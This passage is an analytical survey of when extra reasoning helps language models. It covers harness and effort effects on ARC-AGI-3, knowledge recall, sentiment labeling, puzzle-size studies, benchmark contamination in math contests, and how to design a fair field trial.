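This could change the ranking. Claude Opus 5 had led with 30.2%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score with Sol's 38.3%. The comparison doesn't establish which model is better. OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, on which Sol had already scored higher than on the leaderboard's games (13.3% against 7.8%). ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high effort, for lack of time, and OpenAI did not run Opus 5 with the new settings.

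ARC Prize had deliberately kept its harness simple so that every model would face the same conditions and its weaknesses would be easy to see. OpenAI argues that its models are trained to keep their reasoning and do so in its products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning measures something no customer would use. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that he accepted settings that are available to every customer and that nobody developed for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes the comparison less equal, but thought this acceptable if the testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

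In September ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results both ways. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

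With the standard harness, going from medium to max effort added 24 points, perhaps because thinking harder before each move partly made up for the deleted reasoning. With the adapter, every setting scored near the maximum, and the differences of a point or so are weak evidence of which is best. The standard results alone would suggest that GPT-6 Astra needs a large thinking budget for these games, while the adapter results alone would suggest that medium is enough.

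Higher effort also cost less in both harnesses, because the model thought more per move but needed fewer moves to finish a game, and so used fewer tokens overall. An effort setting is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a model uses on a long task.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose two models' scores rise towards a ceiling as the number of thinking tokens T grows:

model A: 60 × (1 − e^(−T / 2,000))

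model B: 80 × (1 − e^(−T / 10,000))

Model A gets most of its possible gain from a short reasoning chain and never scores above 60%, while Model B needs longer chains but can reach 80%.

| Thinking tokens per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.9 | 14.5 |
| 10,000 | 59.6 | 50.6 |
| 15,000 | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 78.5 |

The curves for A and B cross at about 13,800 tokens. A leads by nine points on a leaderboard that allows 10,000 tokens, but B leads by almost 20 points on one that shows each model's best score.

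Price can move the crossing point. If A costs $10 per million tokens and B costs $30, then 40 cents buys 40,000 tokens from A but only about 13,300 from B. At that price A scores 60.0 and B scores 58.9, whereas B would lead by more than 18 points if both models used 40,000 tokens. At one dollar per question B leads by 77 to 60, so the better model depends on how much the user is willing to pay for an answer.

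A chat model stops after a short answer however large the budget, so its score barely changes once the budget covers that answer. A reasoning model's lead therefore grows with the budget until its own score levels off.

### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison includes each model's score at several budgets and whether that score was still rising at the largest. It also includes the tokens each model actually used, the cost, the time, how many attempts the model had, and how it chose among them.

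Two scores are useful when the harness affects results, one from running every model in the same simple harness and one from using the settings each developer recommends to ordinary customers. The first alone can penalise a model for a harness its customers would never use, while the second alone makes it hard to tell a better model from a better harness. ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra gives both.

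Leaderboards differ on whether to show one score per model or several. For CursorBench, a test of coding agents, Epoch AI lists every effort level separately because each level strikes a different balance between score, cost and speed. FrontierCode's developers run each model five times at every effort level and report the results from its best level. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows only that best score.

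Choosing each model's best thinking setting after seeing the scores favours models with many settings. If a model's five settings were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about one point, the highest of the five would overstate the true score by about 1.2 points on average. A model with one setting would not have this bias. The best setting can also be one that a user would not have chosen, as with Opus 5 at medium effort on FrontierCode. Testers can avoid both problems by choosing the setting on one group of questions and reporting the score on another.

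## Which questions gain from more thinking and which do not

More thinking helps most when a question's steps depend on one another, the model can check its answer, and the information it needs is in the prompt, in its memory or available through a tool. Competition mathematics meets all three conditions. Reasoning models gained little on writing fiction and on working out where a photograph was taken, which each fail at least one.

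### Facts the model has to recall

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without a search tool, at increasing levels of thinking. They used SimpleQA, a set of questions resembling web searches, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, so a model could answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer.

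Accuracy barely changed with more reasoning. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort but scored about the same on all three tests. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budget often cut them off before they had finished reasoning.

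With more thinking, the share of wrong answers changed more than accuracy did. On SimpleQA, it rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini. Both changes came mostly from shifts in how willing the models were to answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers at high effort, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, 93.1% of the time it declined to answer instead of finding the right one. Since an accuracy score alone doesn't show these shifts, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the shares of right, wrong and declined answers together.

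Long thinking can also reinforce a wrong first guess. In one chain, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while inventing supporting details. At low effort it had declined to answer the same question. On SimpleQA, the model's wrong final answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through low-effort chains and 17.2% of the way through high-effort ones. The high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the wrong answers appeared after more tokens, which undercuts Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that longer thinking makes the model settle sooner. Better evidence for reinforcement is that the wrong answers kept recurring with new invented details, although the researchers examined this in only one model.

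No amount of thinking can supply a fact that the model never stored. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the trained model holds I bits of information about which one is right. Everything it writes while thinking comes from the same weights, so thinking cannot increase I. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how often the model can be right:

chance of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

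With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ m is 10. A model that holds 3 bits of information will fail at least 60% of the time, however long it thinks. With 9 bits or more, the formula sets no limit. The bound does not determine how much thinking a model needs to fully use the information it has stored.

A search tool overcomes the limit by providing new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the share of wrong answers. Without search, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

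### Turning thinking on and adding more

These flat results seem to conflict with the Google researchers' finding that thinking helps models recall single facts. The Google study compared models with and without thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter thinking with longer thinking. When Zhao and colleagues switched thinking off, most models did worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with thinking off and at a low setting.

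| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 18.3 |

GPT-5 averaged only 477 thinking tokens on SimpleQA and 675 on FRAMES, so the benefit came early and further thinking added little.

Part of GPT-5's gain again comes from answering more often, since with thinking off it declined 75% of the FRAMES questions. But thinking also raised the share of its answers that were correct, from 58% to 81% on FRAMES and from 45% to 74% on SimpleQA.

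With more thinking, Qwen3-14B did not improve on SimpleQA, probably because a model of that size has stored few of the obscure facts it tests. Its score doubled on FRAMES, which requires combining facts.

The number of obscure facts a model stores depends heavily on its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, assembled 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the work of rarely cited researchers, and compared the scores of 93 open models with their numbers of weights. The share of correct answers rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name both the field of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations and one true detail of their work.

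### Judgments about a text

Deciding whether a film review is positive doesn't require multiple steps or obscure knowledge. Huang and Wang report in *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) that reasoning lowered scores on this task by up to 19.9 points. That figure compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which differ in their later training, when the prompt contained no examples. With the best number of examples, both scored 99.3.

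Huang and Wang also tested seven models whose thinking can be turned on or off. The table shows the average change in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, when thinking is turned on. The averages are calculated from their results, first with no examples in the prompt and then with the number of examples that worked best for each mode.

| Task | No examples | Best number of examples | Comparisons in which thinking helped |
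|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | +0.5 | −0.3 | 9 of 14 |
| Product reviews, five grades | +0.5 | −3.0 | 6 of 14 |
| Social media comments, 27 emotions | +4.3 | +3.4 | 12 of 14 |

Turning on thinking in the same model made almost no difference on film reviews, where the models already scored between 95 and 98 without it. On product reviews, the effect ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 12. Only emotion labeling improved consistently, but Magistral accounts for much of the average gain because it started from an unusually low 22.0 and gained 16 points. The other six models gained 2.3 points on average with no examples in the prompt.

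When Huang and Wang read the models' outputs, they found that thinking led models to weigh minor complaints in clearly positive reviews, which occasionally reversed the verdict. The same weighing helped them classify emotions, where models must tell disappointment from sadness or annoyance from anger. Huang and Wang attribute the difference to the number of labels, but the three sets of texts also differ in subject and style, which may also contribute.

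The LSAT, a law school admission test, includes both logical reasoning and reading comprehension questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on 1,037 questions from past tests. Turning thinking on raised GPT-5's accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8%, cutting its errors from about 47 to 12, and raised Claude Opus 4's from 95.4% to 97.9%. Opus 4 gained 3.9 percentage points on logical reasoning, where an answer follows from an argument's structure, and 0.2 on reading comprehension, where the answer depends mostly on what the passage states.

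Thinking can also improve one measure of accuracy without improving another. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) had three open models predict how 500 people in a German survey would answer questions, given their other answers. Thinking did not bring the predictions closer to the real answers on average, but it helped the models rank who would score higher.

### Spelling and counting letters

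A language model reads tokens, not letters, so checking whether a word is a palindrome is harder for it than for a person. Spelling the word out should help. *SyntaxBench* tested this on 800 strings with Qwen3.6-27B, and the result depended on how many example questions with answers were in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off (% correct) | Thinking on (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
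| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

Thinking helped when the prompt contained no examples but hurt when it contained some. With four examples, the model with thinking on still rejected every non-palindrome but recognised only 77% of the palindromes, compared with 91% with thinking off. The examples showed an answer straight after each question, which may have disrupted the model's usual thinking, but the benchmark did not test this.

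Gemma 4 scored about the same with thinking on and off, but this is weak evidence that thinking adds nothing on such tasks, because the test may never have turned thinking on. With four examples, its scores in the two modes were identical to a tenth of a point in eight of twelve conditions, and the log recorded no thinking tokens. The log is unreliable, since it also recorded none on several tasks for gpt-oss-20b, which always thinks, but the identical scores are still a reason to doubt that thinking was on.

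### Puzzles of rising size

The benefit of thinking depends on a question's difficulty as well as its kind. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) first compared models with and without thinking on mathematics, giving both the same total number of tokens. On easier problems, the models without thinking caught up when they could make several attempts. They fell behind on AIME 2024 and further behind on AIME 2025. Either difficulty or the models' familiarity with older problems could explain the widening gap, so the researchers turned to puzzles whose size they could control.

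One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which requires moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The others involved swapping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked the moves. For each puzzle size, the team took 25 samples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and from DeepSeek-R1 and V3.

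On small puzzles, models did as well or better without thinking, and used fewer tokens. Thinking gave a clear advantage on medium puzzles, but on large ones both versions scored almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also thought for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left, and they did no better when the prompt included the full solution procedure.

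*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the collapse to the design of the tests. The river puzzle asks n pairs of people to cross in a boat, under rules about who may be left together. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, listing the moves for 13 disks at about ten tokens each takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, most attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

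The Apple team then dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 disks. The main result held, because the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the models fail well before the token limit and suggested that they choose to stop early. That does not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Lawsen's programs show that the models can write out the method, but Apple's test measures whether they can carry it out without error.

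A rough calculation suggests that each move becomes harder as the stack grows. A small, constant chance of error on each move would by itself produce a collapse of this kind, but it would not fit the five-disk results. An average of 40 correct moves before the first mistake implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve five disks, which need 31 moves, only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved them almost every time.

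Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length problem, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks. On river puzzles that have a solution, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Difficulty therefore depended more on how tightly the rules restrict the choices than on the number of moves, which the Apple team had used to measure it.

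*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treats Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as a serious blow to language models but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a later system that solved 20 disks, just over a million moves, without a mistake. It splits the puzzle into single moves and has separate model calls vote on each one, so an occasional error does no harm.

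Single models have also improved at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks modelled on an international planning competition and checked every solution with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and GPT-5 did about as well as the best conventional planning program, which solved 234. The study did not test the models without thinking, so it shows that the limits of 2025 were not fixed but does not show how much thinking contributed to the change.

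### Exceptions to the pattern

The table lists the three conditions alongside the effect of turning thinking on. The entries are approximate because a model's ability to check an answer is a matter of degree.

| Question | Dependent steps | Checkable by the model | Information at hand | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Often | Yes | Large gain |
| Several facts combined | Some | Rarely | If stored | Often a large gain, then little more |
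| One obscure fact | No | Rarely | If stored | Gain if stored, otherwise none |
| One of 27 emotions | No | No | Yes | Small gain |
| Positive or negative review | No | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Tower of Hanoi, medium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gain |
| Tower of Hanoi, large | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in the models of 2025 |

Questions about single facts and emotion labels gain from more thinking, even though they have no steps to work through. The model can write out related facts or compare several similar emotions before it commits to an answer. Recognizing a positive review rarely requires either, and a model that looks for more evidence may only find reasons to doubt a correct first impression.

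A large Tower of Hanoi puzzle meets every condition, but thinking still failed on it. Whether a model can carry out the steps reliably depends on its training as well as on the question. Another such case, in *SyntaxBench*, is finding the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another, which takes a table where each entry depends on earlier ones. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6 got 29.8% right with thinking on and 32.8% with it off. Gpt-oss-20b, a smaller reasoning model, scored 89.0%, so a model can solve the task with written steps if it uses them well.

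Models also don't always make the checks they could. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources that describe their methods in detail, some with plausible numbers and some with numbers that make no sense. Three Claude models and Qwen3 32B trusted both kinds about equally, with thinking on or off. They could have noticed the bad numbers by reasoning about them, but they seem to have decided to trust the sources because of the detailed descriptions before they began thinking. Constraint problems also gained least in GIM when the budget rose from low to medium, although a model can check each constraint in turn.

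Thinking has mixed results on trick questions. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, Claude Opus with thinking had the best score (87%) on questions that tempt the reader into a default assumption, while GPT-4o Mini scored 7%. On questions that turn on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with thinking had the lowest score (47%) and GPT-4o Mini the highest (73%). These comparisons are between different models, and the percentages suggest about 15 questions per category, so the second gap is about four questions.

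## Whether the lead holds on new problems and in real work

Many standard tests have been on the public internet for years, and developers train models on much of it, so part of the reasoning models' lead could come from training on those questions or similar ones. In mathematics, contests held after a model's release are a good check on this. There is much less evidence from ordinary work, because most field studies measure the overall effect of AI and do not compare reasoning models with chat models.

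### Contamination

A test is contaminated when a model's training includes its questions or answers. Developers can also contaminate a test indirectly by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best on it. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) reduced both risks in *MathArena* by running models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event.

They also estimated how far contamination had inflated scores on the 2024 AIME. Comparing a model's 2024 and 2025 scores directly would not work, because one year's problems may be harder than the other's. They used human contestants as the yardstick instead:

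excess = model's 2024 score − 2024 score of the human percentile that matches the model in 2025

Suppose a model scores 60% on the 2025 exam, level with the top 5% of contestants. If the top 5% scored 65% in 2024, the model should also score about 65% on the 2024 exam. If it scored 80%, the difference in difficulty between the exams wouldn't explain the extra 15 points.

Many models had an excess of 10 to 20 points on the AIME. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had an excess of about 40 points. Contamination can therefore inflate reasoning models' scores as well as chat models'. The excess was much smaller on the HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues think its problems are less likely to be in training data because the contest is less prominent.

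New competitions can still reuse old problems. The researchers found similar versions online of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of the eight were easy, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results.

### New contests

The 2025 AIME and HMMT took place in February, after all six models in the table had come out. Each model attempted every problem four times, and the scores are the average percentage of correct answers.

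| Chat model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Reasoning model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0 | 13.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.5 | 13.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 5.8 | o1 (medium effort) | 81.7 | 48.3 |

o1 kept its lead over GPT-4o on new problems. In OpenAI's figures, it led by 65 points on the 2024 AIME, and on the 2025 exam it led by 70. The two comparisons used different problems, testers and effort settings for o1, so the five extra points mean little, but memorised problems cannot explain such a large gap on a new exam. The margin of error on each score is between 4 and 9 points, much smaller than any of the gaps.

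o1's lead over GPT-4o was widest in algebra and combinatorics, at about 62 points each. GPT-4o solved none of the combinatorics problems in any of its attempts, while o1 got 61.8% of them right. In geometry and number theory the lead was about 48 points. Balunovic and colleagues note that weaker models can solve the simpler geometry problems by putting the figure on coordinates and calculating, which may be why GPT-4o did better there.

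More thinking also helped on the new exams. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out two weeks before the HMMT, scored 28.3% on it at low effort, 53.3% at medium and 67.5% at high. On the AIME, its score rose from 48.3% at low effort to 86.7% at high.

MathArena later stopped testing chat models because they consistently did worse than reasoning models. That was reasonable for a leaderboard, but its results for contests since then don't show how large the lead is.

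One reasoning model's lead over another is less stable across different kinds of mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only 7.5 percentage points apart on the AIME. Models were also tested, with the ability to run code, on recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a program. GPT-5 solved 55% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.5%.

Written proofs were a harder test in 2025. Balunovic and colleagues gave six reasoning models the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where human judges mark full proofs out of a total of 42 points. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5 scored 16, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3 and o4-mini 6, while a bronze medal required 19. o4-mini had scored 91.7% on the AIME, where only the final answer counts. One judge who reviewed the unselected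 proofs estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without the selection step.

Unreleased models did far better on the same problems. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. About 10% of the human contestants reached that level.

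Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 gold medals were less of a jump than they seemed. When public models did badly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March 2025, its author had already noticed that o3-mini produced much of the material needed for several of the solutions, and expected small improvements to be enough. On this reading, the gold medals came from making better use of an ability that earlier models already had.

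By 2026 proof contests had become easy for the strongest models. ETH SRI, the Zurich laboratory behind MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on a set of research-level questions. GPT-5.5 came out in April, the month after the contest, so unlike the models in the 2025 figures, it could have been trained on the contest problems, although a month leaves little time for that.

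The software company Cline ran its own test on the 2026 IMO. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* lists the best score of each model, which may be higher than a typical attempt:

| Model | Best score (out of 42) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

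The median human contestant also scored 16. Price predicted scores poorly, since GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 at less than a fifth of the cost. The table has only one line per model, so it cannot show how much of any score came from thinking.

### Preparing for a test without seeing it

A private test stops a model from memorising the questions, but a developer can still prepare it for that type of question. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its first two sets of grid puzzles, and that developers trained models on very large numbers of similar puzzles. How well such training works depends on how many kinds of puzzle there are. If every puzzle applied three operations in a row, chosen from 20 operations such as rotating or filling a shape, there would be 20³ = 8,000 kinds, and a million practice puzzles would cover each kind about 125 times on average. With six operations, there would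 be 64 million kinds, and a million puzzles would cover fewer than 2% of them.

The foundation's evidence concerns Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at great length. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of whole numbers, while people see each number as a fixed colour. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the test prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the benchmark's own colours for those numbers.

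The model had evidently learned to recognise ARC data by its format, but this doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of synthetic puzzles. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with code that displays them, so the model could have learned which number stands for which colour from ordinary pre-training text. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help much in working out an unfamiliar puzzle's rule.

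Entrants in the foundation's own competition openly prepare this way. The team that won in 2025, with a score of 24%, generated many synthetic puzzles and trained a model with only 4 billion weights on them. Its system then trained further on the example grids of each test puzzle before answering.

The target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* was 85% on a private set of puzzles, within fixed limits on computing power. A year later, four teams passed it, according to results that the foundation released on 4 December and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The winning systems run offline and their code is public.

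*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion weights. Several copies of the model work separately, each writing and testing a program to turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The selected entry also used weights trained with extra reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component produced the score.

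These results show that a system can now solve hidden puzzles of a familiar type without the internet and on modest hardware, but they are weaker evidence of general reasoning. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The best commercial reasoning model of mid-2025, which was far larger, had scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

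*ARC Prize 2025* describes an even smaller system, CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and no pre-training. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, and it solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set this way. DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.8% on that benchmark, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. CompressARC does all its computation at test time, yet nobody would expect it to answer a chemistry question. A high score on one family of puzzles doesn't show that a method works elsewhere, whether its computation happens in training or at test time.

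A new kind of test is more informative, at least when it first appears. The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 games checked each new game against the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The scoring compares the number of moves a player needs with the number people need, and it ignores thinking between moves. This favours models that think for a long time, because planning each move doesn't lower their score.

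Reasoning models failed these games at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, whereas people can solve every game. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the games, although OpenAI says it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The harness explains only part of Sol's low score, since Sol still did badly on the public games when it could keep its reasoning.

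The best score with the standard harness rose from below 1% to 81.2% in nine months. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached that score by December, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% when it could carry its reasoning from move to move. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning in general and how much from practice on similar games. Practising on the public games alone may not be enough to do well on the hidden ones, since one entrant told ARC Prize that public results were an unreliable guide to hidden ones.

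### Open problems in mathematics

No model can have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked it.

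That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent running nonstop. It is among the largest known uses of test-time compute on one question. A computation of this size is useful only because a proof checker can recognise a correct result among thousands of failures. Faisal makes a similar point in his account of the ARC Prize results, that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

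The proof shows that gains from reasoning extend beyond contest problems with known answers to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is weak evidence about transfer to other fields, because developers have trained models on mathematics more than on almost any other subject. It also cannot show how much the reasoning training contributed, because nobody has reported giving 10,000 copies of a chat model the same problem and the same 88 hours. A single success also does not show how many other open problems the agents would have failed to solve.

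A dispute over credit makes the result harder to interpret. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started from a promising method, they did not have to find one themselves. The proof would still be remarkable, but it would show less about how models approach a problem with no hint.

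### Medicine, office work and software

Results are more mixed on the tasks closest to ordinary work than in contests. OpenAI's raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for personal writing, and larger test-time budgets did not improve results on health questions. Thinking raised scores by only a few points on actuarial questions, and Claude Opus 5 got its best FrontierCode result at medium effort.

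All of these are still tests, with a fixed request and a grader. In a real job, the worker has to decide what to ask, notice a wrong answer and fit the result into other work. Among programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

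A standard formula shows how a large gain in one part of a job can produce a small gain in the whole. Let s be the share of the work that is coding and k the factor by which AI speeds coding up. The whole job then speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

A 180% increase in coding activity corresponds to k = 2.8, and a 30% increase in releases corresponds to a speed-up of 1.3 for the whole job. These figures are consistent if coding is about 36% of the work. A better model that doubled coding speed again would then raise the overall speed-up only from 1.30 to about 1.42, and one that coded instantly would raise it to 1.56. This calculation is rough because it uses the study's highest figure and treats more coding activity as faster coding. But it suggests that a reasoning model could double a chat model's output on programming tests with little visible difference in the number of products released.

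The study measures the effect of AI as a whole, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models helped more than chat models would have. Hong's November 2026 Epoch AI article on real work doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because it compares two reasoning models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Earlier field studies have the opposite problem, because many of the people in them probably used no reasoning model. *ARC Prize 2025* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its thinking mode. Paying customers and programmers may well use it more. Still, a small benefit from AI measured in 2024 or 2025 may mostly reflect chat models, and a larger benefit in 2026 could come from reasoning, newer models or better tools around them.

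### A decisive field test

A test that could answer the question would use one set of weights with thinking on and off, and assign each real task to a condition at random. Random assignment by task also spreads the differences between skilled and unskilled workers evenly. Three conditions would separate thinking from the mere use of more computation:

| Condition | Thinking | Attempts per task | Tokens used |
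|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Off | One | Few |
| Repeated | Off | Several, from which the model picks one | As many as in the long condition |
| Long | On | One | Many |

The difference between the short and repeated conditions measures what extra computation adds without a thinking phase. The difference between the repeated and long conditions measures what one long chain of thought adds beyond that. For models that always think, the researchers could only compare low and high effort.

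Workers should not know which condition they are in. This is difficult because an answer that takes five minutes gives the condition away. Researchers could make every answer arrive after the same wait, but they would still have to record how long the model actually took and count that time against it, since a slow answer can hold up a whole job.

The outcome has to matter after the task is over. In medicine, it could be whether the diagnosis matched the one doctors settled on after further tests. In software, it could be whether a change was still in the product three months later. In an office, it could be whether a manager who did not know the condition accepted the document without changes.

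The number of tasks must be large, because the likely differences are small. For a success rate p and a difference d between two conditions, the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

tasks per condition ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Detecting a five-point difference when the success rate is about 60% takes about 1,540 tasks per condition, or about 4,600 for all three. Detecting a ten-point difference would take a quarter as many. Thirty problems can be enough to detect a 45-point lead on a benchmark, but a field trial of that size would almost certainly fail to detect the three- or four-point gain that thinking gave on actuarial questions.

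Forecasting would be the easiest place to start, because the answers don't exist when the model makes its prediction, so contamination is impossible, and nobody has to grade the results by hand. Researchers could give all three conditions the same questions on the same day and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens, an 80% forecast scores 0.04 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. All three conditions would need identical tool access, because a model that can search for that day's news has an advantage unrelated to how long it thinks.
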